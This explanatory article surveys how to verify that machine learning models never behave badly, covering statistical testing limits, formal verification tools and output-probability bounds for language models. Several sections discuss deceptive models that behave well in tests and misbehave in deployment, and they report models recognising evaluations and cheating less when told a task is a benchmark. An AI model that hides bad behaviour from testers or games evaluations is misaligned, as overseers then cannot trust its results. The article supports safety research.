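# Verifying that a machine learning model cannot exhibit worst-case behaviour

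## What a worst-case guarantee claims and why testing cannot give one

A worst-case guarantee for a machine learning model is a justified claim about every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The claim may be that the model will not do a certain thing on any of these inputs, or that its probability of failure is no higher than a certain limit. Worst-case behaviour is the worst thing the model would do on any input in the set, however rare that input is.

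Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, work mostly with evidence that falls short of a worst-case guarantee. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behaviour. These methods mainly record what a model did on particular inputs, and it is hard to get from that to a claim about all inputs.

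### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its weights are the constants in that calculation, set during training and then the same for every input. A large model has many billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. The calculation runs in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input.

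The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is the simplest design. Each unit (a "neuron") multiplies the incoming activations by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer with ReLU computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming activations, W the table of weights and b the list of constants. Because of the nonlinear function, a small change in the input can switch many neurons on or off. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and worst-case questions would be easy to answer.

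Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of activations. Its layers alternate between attention, which brings each position information from earlier ones, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. The output is a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The pick can vary between runs, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

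Developers set a model's weights indirectly. They choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are on the training examples, and use gradient descent to lower it. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. This procedure selects for low loss on the training data, but it does not specify what the network does on other inputs or what mechanism it uses.

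Researchers who try to recover the mechanism describe it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as "this passage is in French". A circuit is a group of connected components that computes something from features. Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) gives the example of induction heads, attention components that continue the pattern "A B … A" with "B". If "Anna Kowalska" appeared earlier in a text, they raise the probability of "Kowalska" after the next "Anna".

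### Average performance and the single bad case

The usual way to assess a model is to train it on one dataset and test it on another. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) points out that this measures average-case performance. A model can do very well on average and still have a terrible worst case. The paper's best-known example is an image classifier that labels a photograph a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. When carefully calculated noise changes each pixel by at most 0.0078, too little for a person to notice, the classifier labels the picture a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

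A model that performs well on average can fail badly even without a malicious attacker. Kohli and colleagues describe software agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in a three-dimensional maze, yet failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never produced such a maze, but a deliberate search did. The agents still failed on many of the mazes it found after the researchers removed most of the complications.

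How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. If a translation system garbles one sentence in ten thousand, the user tries again and the developer adds the sentence to the training data. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that this approach is inadequate for powerful systems, because a catastrophic failure could quickly do irreversible damage. Good average performance on familiar inputs is therefore not enough for such a system. Its failures must not be too bad, even on new inputs and even when they are very improbable. Christiano focused on "malign" failures, in which a system uses its competence for a harmful end, and excluded failures of simple incompetence. He still considered the difficulty of the worst case one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with present-day machine learning might be impossible.

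Deliberately searching for failures works better than random sampling, but a search that finds none is hard to interpret. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that looked robust under weak attacks scored essentially 0% under stronger ones. In a simple model from Christiano, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The thirtieth then takes about 34 years of computing, and a thousand times more computing power would uncover only ten more. Later failures will still appear in real-world use, which involves far more trials than any test programme.

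### What a clean run of tests supports

The limit of random testing can be calculated. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets, and testers try n inputs, chosen independently. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, the testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The cut-off is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the cut-off is p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

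| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A service that answers a billion requests a day could therefore pass 10,000 tests without a failure and still fail 300,000 times a day. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. A thousand machines could run that many in five weeks if each test took a second, but they would need more than three centuries if each test were an hour of work by an AI agent.

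The person or program judging the outputs must also notice each failure. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The most fragile condition is that the test inputs resemble those in deployment. The limit of 3/n holds only for the distribution that the testers sampled, meaning the range of inputs and how often each one occurs. If no input is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment stays below 3k/n. With k at 1,000, a limit of one in a billion needs three trillion tests without a failure. For inputs that occur in deployment but never in testing, k has no finite value, and no number of tests can limit the failure rate.

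### Models that can tell a test from deployment

Ordinary software also meets new inputs in deployment, but the special worry with capable AI models is that the difference between testing and deployment may itself cause the failure. Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it understands its training and behaves well in order to get through it, not merely if it is able to lie. Such a model could hold back a harmful act until it had evidence of being in real use, such as control of real money or news of events that took place after the tests. It would never fail in testing, and its failure rate in deployment could be anything, so a tester would learn nothing more about its conduct in deployment by collecting more clean runs.

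For that to happen, a model must be able to recognise a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and by late 2026 it was common in frontier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports figures from Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations went through each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, the score was 6 or more, the level at which the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a real choice. As cheema complains, Anthropic's wording leaves the prevalence unclear, and the company hardly estimates how the awareness changed what the model did. Reading the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion would not settle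 either question, since Anthropic described the awareness of an earlier model, Mythos 5, as "not always verbalized".

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one rather artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

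By contrast, a larger comparison at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models it covered did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its results, but stating an objective for the evaluation shifted them substantially, in one direction if the objective was right and in the other if it was wrong.

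That is reassuring about those six models, which do not seem to behave well just because they are being tested, but much less reassuring about the sampling bound. All six behaved differently in the two settings, so the assumption that test results carry over failed, though it happened to fail in the safe direction. With a deceptive model, one could not count on the failure being in that direction. Monitoring in deployment samples the right distribution, but it detects a catastrophe only once it has begun.

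### The four parts of a guarantee

Any guarantee has to settle four things, and claims that sound alike often differ in one of them.

The property is what the model must or must not do. For the sloth classifier, it could be "the label stays *three-toed sloth*". Kohli and colleagues treat such a property as a mathematical relation that must hold between the network's inputs and outputs. "Never helps a user do serious harm" is also a property, but nobody knows how to write it as such a relation.

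The property and a set of inputs together make up the specification. In the sloth example, the set could be every image that differs from the original by at most 0.0078 in each pixel. That is about two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which leaves five choices for each colour value, and a modest image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. The number of images in even this narrow set therefore has over 100,000 digits. They cannot all be checked one at a time, so, as Kohli and colleagues wrote, "no amount of testing can formally guarantee" good behaviour.

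Guarantees also differ in strength. A guarantee that is certain allows no exceptions within the set. A probabilistic guarantee limits how often failures occur, so it needs a stated distribution as well as a set. A heuristic guarantee rests on an argument that seems good and may have a good record, but has not been proven always to give correct conclusions.

Finally, the user must trust the program that checked the proof and the company that deployed the network. A proof about a network's weights is worth little if the program has a bug or the company deploys different weights. If the property is "produces no output that the judge would call catastrophic", the user must also trust the judge to recognise catastrophic outputs.

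The rule of three is also a guarantee under this scheme. It covers any property that the judge of the outputs can detect, on inputs from the test distribution, and it is probabilistic, with 95% confidence. Its weakness is that one has to trust that deployment will resemble the tests.

### Understanding a part and searching the whole

Since watching outputs runs into this limit, many researchers want to look inside the network instead. This has a similar limit, because understanding one component doesn't establish what is true of all of them. Hubinger explains the difference using quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" or "there exists". Best-case transparency means picking a piece of the model and understanding it, such as learning what a particular attention head does, and involves no quantifier. Worst-case transparency means being able to settle whether a given structure exists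 anywhere in the model. If P(c) stands for "component c helps the model detect that it is in deployment", best-case work establishes whether P(c) is true for some chosen c, while a safety claim needs "there is no c such that P(c)".

One example is enough to prove that a network contains something, but proving that it does not requires an inspector to account for the entire network. A team that understood 95% of a model's components still could not rule out deception, because it could be in the remaining 5%. Hubinger notes that deception could also arise from the way components interact, even if the team understands each one separately. He therefore sees alignment as mainly a worst-case problem, in which people need to know that "no part of the model is dangerous", not just that one part is safe.

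This approach is attractive because it replaces a search over inputs with a search over the model. If a network contains a mechanism for recognising deployment and misbehaving there, an inspector might find that mechanism without constructing the input that triggers it. Hubinger asks only for tools that work on the models training would actually produce, not on every conceivable network. He still treats deceptive models as a separate and harder problem, because they might work against the inspection.

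Searching the whole model is one of several proposed routes to a guarantee. In formal verification, researchers try to prove mathematically, from the weights, that a network meets its specification. In related work, they seek provable limits on what a language model will output. The most ambitious interpretability researchers hope to understand every component of a model, and some would turn the resulting explanation into a proof about its performance. Hubinger mainly emphasises transparency tools that stay accurate even after developers train a model on the tools' output. Others would calculate from the weights how often a model fails, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. Sceptics doubt that any of these methods will yield a guarantee for the most capable models, and would have developers combine several kinds of partial evidence.

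## Proving a property of a network from its weights

Some claims about what a trained network does on a given set of inputs can be proved mathematically. In formal verification, a program called a verifier searches for such a proof. It works out what the network could output anywhere in the set, rather than trying inputs one at a time.

Proving a property from a network's weights requires people to take less on trust than any other route to a guarantee. Nobody has to understand the network or be right about what a component does. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an automatic tool because they thought people could not make sense of the structure of large networks, and so could not reason about them by hand. Evaluation awareness does not undermine a proof, because the proof does not depend on how the model behaves in tests. A sound verifier will not declare the model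 safe if any input in the set being checked leads to a forbidden output, however rare that input is.

### The problem and a small example

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the problem in its usual form. Take a network f, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, and show that

for every x in X, f(x) is not in S.

X is usually a box, meaning that each input number can vary within its own interval, and S is usually the set of outputs that meet some linear conditions. For example, an image classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so "the label stays *three-toed sloth*" means that the sloth score is higher than every other label's score for every input in X. A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output is in S), or no answer because it ran out of time or its method was too imprecise. A complete verifier would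 always find a proof or a counterexample if it had enough time.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to verify by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = b − a.

The property to prove is that the output y is never negative.

The simplest method carries intervals through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so after the ReLU a lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does b. This gives a lower bound on y of 0 − 1 = −1. The bound is sound, since y never goes below −1, but it is too loose to prove the property. For y to reach −1, a would have to be 1, which requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while b would have to be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0. The method ignores the fact that both units receive the same inputs. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from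 layer to layer.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, trace most of the loss to what they call unstable units. A unit is stable if the number going into its ReLU keeps the same sign throughout the set. The ReLU then either passes every number through unchanged or always gives zero, and it causes no trouble. Here b is stable and a is unstable, so it makes sense to split the problem on a:

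- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then a = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then a = x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so the property holds. Two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs.

### Linear bounds, and branch and bound

Splitting on every unstable unit would take far too long in a large network, so verifiers first try to get better bounds without it. The leading method is linear bound propagation, and its best-known version is called CROWN. Instead of an interval, it gives each unstable unit a straight line above its ReLU and another below. Suppose the number z going into the unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

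αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. To find a lower bound on the output, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each unit by its lower line where the unit pushes the output up and by its upper line where the unit pushes it down. At the end it has a linear formula in the inputs, and finding the minimum of such a formula over a box is trivial.

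In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so a is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting this gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

This is twice as good as the interval bound, but it is still not a proof. Other verifiers use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre point and a list of directions, with a limit on how far the point can move along each. Because different units share the same directions, a zonotope also keeps some of the connections between units that intervals lose.

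Branch and bound combines linear bounds with splitting. The verifier first bounds the whole problem and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it picks an unstable unit, splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off, and computes a new bound for each. It closes the cases whose bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. It can also split the input box into smaller boxes. Meanwhile it searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one.

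The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026. It tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as possible, and builds the conditions of each case into the bounds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Because the inequality above holds for every α in the range, a badly chosen slope makes the bound looser but not incorrect.

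A network with n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 such units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than any computer could ever check. In practice the search usually ends much sooner, because fixing a few units narrows the range of the others. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units made all the rest stable.

### Why no method is fast on every network

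Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input violates the property. If someone supplies such an input, it is easy to check, and yes-or-no problems with this feature make up the class NP. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP.

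Verification is difficult because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(1 − A − B − C) outputs 1 when all three are false and 0 otherwise. For "not C", the unit uses 1 − C instead of C. A network can add up the outputs for all the conditions and use a few more units to make sure that every input is exactly 0 or 1. A method that could always tell quickly whether the sum can reach zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

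In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The NP-completeness result still stands because it never relied on that conjecture, and whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms remains open. The refutation removes the usual argument that verification must take exponential time in the worst case, but the verifiers in use still do.

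NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. The 2026 competition included 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks in roughly this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes, however, that the best verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness. They remain sound but leave some questions unanswered.

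### The collision-avoidance networks

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right.

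Earlier certification work on such systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even if none of these had failed, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 500,000 encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs instead. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also proved for 41 networks that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and the tool ran out of time on the remaining four networks.

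One of the properties was false for 35 networks. In some situations with a distant aircraft, they gave "clear of conflict" the worst score of any advice. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property needed correcting. Choosing the right property is much harder for a system that talks to people than for one that steers aircraft.

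Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The 2026 competition applied the same ten properties to the various networks, which made 186 questions, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered all 186. The winner took about two seconds on many of them.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The competition's organisers run every tool on rented machines of the same cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The best tool on each benchmark, a set of related instances, gets a score of 100, and the others get scores in proportion to their points. For most instances, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that violates the property.

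Thirteen tools took part in the main track, which had 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points, and had also come first the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It received no penalties for wrong answers in the main track, whereas NeuralSAT received 94.

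α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers, all of which it solved. Without that benchmark its share is 91%. The results for individual benchmarks differ much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
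| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TLL Verify Bench (randomly generated networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (very small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers (very small photographs) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

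The number of parameters (weights and constants) is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and the tool had a perfect score on both. The vision transformers have almost 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet the tool left more than a third of their instances unresolved. The number of parameters largely determines how long one round of bounding takes, but the number of rounds depends on how many units are unstable.

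That depends heavily on the size of the input set. In the two-unit example, suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 0.2, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then x₁ − x₂ is always negative, both units are stable, and plain intervals give the exact answer without any splitting. A huge network can be just as easy to verify if its inputs hardly vary. The VGG16 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 in under half a minute each, but needed about 18 minutes for each of the other three.

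The number of inputs matters because a verifier can also split the input box. Halving the range of each input gives 32 smaller boxes when there are five inputs. When there are 3,072, the number of boxes has more than 900 digits. This helps explain how tools can handle a network with 67 million parameters, many of them zero, when it has only two inputs.

Transformers pose a further difficulty because attention multiplies activations by one another, which is harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The properties to be proved allow each colour value to change by one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The score of 123 out of 200 is low partly because the benchmark's designers kept only the difficult cases. They removed pictures whose properties a simple version of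 CROWN could already prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, taking little more than a second on each. That would be a remarkable advance if correct, but for up to 77 of the instances, no other tool confirmed the result. The benchmark's designers point out that it is also bad at exposing unsound tools, because it contains almost no images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Until someone checks its proofs, the winner's 62% is a safer figure for the state of the art.

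### What rounding does to a proof

Most verifiers treat networks as if they calculated with real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two machines running the same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and a proof that the output y is never negative might not hold on either machine if y comes very close to zero.

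The verifier itself is also subject to rounding error. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating point, so Katz and colleagues used floating point. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and started again from the original equations if it exceeded one millionth. They admitted that this increased confidence without guaranteeing soundness. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but this is still not standard.

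Rounding also complicates the judging. In earlier years, the organisers of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted set, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly inside the set. If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that a borderline case can still turn out differently on other software.

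A developer can avoid most of this by proving slightly more than necessary, for instance that y is always at least 0.001. The developer then has to show that the total rounding error on the actual hardware is always less than 0.001.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, which is another reason for caution. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual attacks, and even α,β-CROWN received a penalty for one of its 60 answers on it. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

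### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is an alternative for networks that are too large for these methods, and it needs no access to the weights. The 2019 version by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an input, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise added to each input number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

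Suppose f gives the leading label to noisy copies with probability at least p₁, and any other label with probability at most p₂. Then g keeps its label under every change to the input whose Euclidean length is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If all one knows about p₂ is that it is at most 1 − p₁, the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). The reasoning is that a change of length d merely shifts the centre of the noise. Such a shift can lower the leading label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ) at worst, and this stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The argument assumes nothing about the inside of f, so it works for a network of any size or design.

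The probability p₁ has to be estimated by sampling, so the rule of three applies again. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p₁ is at least 0.99997 with 95% confidence, and R is about 4σ. Reaching 5σ would take about ten million copies. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise and the classifier less accurate.

The more inputs a network has, the less a given radius allows them all to change at once. With colour values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, those 100,000 copies give a radius of about 1. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value from black almost to white, or change all 150,528 values of a VGG16 picture by 0.0026 each, which is less than one step of brightness.

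The guarantee applies to the smoothed version g, not to the original network f. A company that wants to rely on it has to deploy g, which means running f many times for each input. The guarantee covers every input within the radius, which ordinary sampling cannot do. Its confidence level refers only to the chance that the sample of noise was misleading.

### Local properties of small networks

Most of these results are local, meaning that each proof covers only small changes to one chosen image and establishes nothing about other images. Nearly all the networks are also tiny by the standards of modern AI. Someone worried about an AI agent could fairly question whether these results are relevant to it.

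Verification can cover more than the neighbourhood of one chosen input. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole types of encounter, and another benchmark in the competition tests whether a safety condition for a control system holds in every state within its permitted range. The leading tools solved all 12 of its instances, though the systems have no more than six state variables. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* is about robustness for all pairs of similar inputs. Such a property needs an exception near the border between two labels, where some tiny change is bound to alter the answer. The competition's new format for properties can also express comparisons between two runs of a network, or between two networks.

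The changes can also be realistic distortions rather than arbitrary noise. One benchmark joins an image generator to a classifier of handwritten digits, and tools have to determine whether the classifier withstands realistic slanting of the digits. Several tools solved all 72 of the benchmark's problems. But the proof covers only the distortions that the generator can produce, so users have to trust that it imitates real ones well.

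Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this certified training makes it less accurate. Even a modest increase in the size of the guaranteed region makes the network much less useful. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with ten labels, ordinary classifiers label over 95% of the test pictures correctly, but without any proof. One certified network in the competition labels 83.5% correctly, and for 66.0% α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct when each colour value changes by up to two brightness steps. For a similar network trained to withstand eight steps, the figures drop to 57.2% and 35.5%.

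One proposal for large models, made with the competition's text benchmark, is to verify a small classifier that screens messages before they reach the large model. The benchmark's classifiers detect, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. Each has about 4,000 parameters and receives a sentence as a list of 30 numbers computed by a separate language model. Of the 1,080 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 418 and refuted 662, although the classifiers had been trained to be robust. Each proof covers only a box of these numbers, so it guarantees nothing about a rephrased sentence whose numbers fall outside the box.

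*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works on the large model directly. It computes guaranteed bounds for attention in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. A straightforward zonotope would need about 590,000 directions for each attention score. The method instead calculates the bounds directly from the formula for the score, which reduces the time to roughly a second per sample. The experiments cover the first two layers, one at a time, in small neighbourhoods around five samples. This is progress on model size, but bounds on attention in one layer are still far from bounds on what the whole model will write.

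## Bounds on what a language model will output

Bound propagation takes a range for each input number and computes limits on a few output numbers from a single run of the network. This suits language models poorly. A prompt is a list of tokens, and replacing one word with another changes the input in one large step. A property such as "never writes out a customer's password" concerns hundreds of consecutive runs, one for each output token.

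Verifiers for text classifiers avoid the first problem by working on the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tries to prove that a small transformer's classification of a sentence as positive or negative stays the same when these numbers vary within a given distance. Some synonyms may lie within that distance, but most of the region corresponds to no word. The models also only classify text and do not generate it.

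The attention step in the middle of the calculation is also hard to bound. To score how relevant one token is to another, a transformer multiplies two lists of activations entry by entry and sums the products. When both factors vary, their product forms a saddle-shaped surface, which a plane fits poorly. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, the two upper bounds that Liu and colleagues combine are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. Both give 1 at q = k = 0, where the product is 0. No plane can give a tighter upper bound there, because the product is 1 at two opposite corners. A typical attention head sums 64 such products, divides by 8 and exponentiates the result. An error of 1 in every product would inflate the final value by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000.

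The transformer then divides each exponential by their sum, a step called softmax, so each token's weight depends on every other token's score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact worst case of this step when a verifier has only an interval for each score. With K tokens, the worst case always occurs at one of K + 1 combinations of interval ends, which a computer can check almost instantly. On a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with each picture cut into 16 pieces, this method raised the share of pictures with a proof from 20% to 78%. But in a test on synthetic attention problems, the share of problems with a proof fell from 18% with four tokens to under 1% with 16 and zero with 32. No method that uses only the intervals can do better, so a verifier for longer texts would have to track how the scores vary together.

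### Searching the tree of responses

Two groups therefore fix one prompt and instead bound the probability that the model's response to it breaks a rule. They run the network and use the next-token probabilities it computes, so they do not need to bound anything inside it.

The probability μ(s) of a response s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the marker that ends it. The quantity to bound is

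q = the sum of μ(s) over all responses s that break the rule.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are nearly 10⁸³ sequences of just 16 tokens, so nobody can add up the whole sum. Often, though, a small number of responses account for most of the probability. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this in a search that works as follows:

1. The search starts with the empty response, which has probability 1.
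2. It takes the most probable open branch and runs the model on it once. This run, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token, and each token starts a new branch.
3. A program acting as judge checks the finished responses. If no continuation can undo a violation, it can also check unfinished ones and close those that already break the rule.
4. The search stops when no open branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it runs out of forward passes.

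Let V be the total probability of the branches found to break the rule, and U the total for the branches still open. Everything in an open branch might turn out to be harmless or to break the rule, so at every point in the search

V ≤ q ≤ V + U.

For example, suppose a model that tidies a folder has only three tokens, "copy", "move" and "delete", plus an end marker. The rule forbids "delete", and ε is 0.07. The first forward pass gives "copy" a probability of 0.60, "move" 0.30, "delete" 0.02 and the end marker 0.08. The search expands "copy" next because it is the most probable open branch. After "copy", the model gives the same four options probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.75. Multiplying these by 0.60 gives sequence probabilities of 0.06, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.45. After "move", the probabilities are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and multiplying them by 0.30 gives 0.03, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.18.

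| Forward passes | Branch expanded | Breaks the rule (V) | Safe | Still open (U) | Bounds on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty response | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 to 0.92 |
| 2 | "copy" | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| 3 | "move" | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

The search stops with four branches still open because none has a probability above 0.06. The final bounds are 0.18 apart, much more than ε, because ε limits the probability of each open branch, not the total.

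In a later revision of the paper, Suresh and colleagues prove that no other order reaches the tolerance in fewer forward passes. A sequence is never more probable than its beginning, so taking the most probable branch first expands exactly those unfinished sequences whose probability is above ε. In the example, these are the empty response, "copy" and "move". Any other search that expands one branch per pass must also expand all of these, or it will leave a branch above ε open. The theorem does not show that this order is the quickest way to find violations. The researchers also tried a search that favoured parts of the tree where it had already found violations. It needed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many forward passes and changed the number of prompts it could prove risky by at most two in 300.

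### Results on short responses

The first version of the paper included a test on 100 maths problems, with at most 100 forward passes for each. The bounds on Llama 3.3 70B's average probability of a correct answer were 43.5% and 45.4%. With the same budget, sampling responses and adding up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones gave looser bounds of 43.0% and 55.2%.

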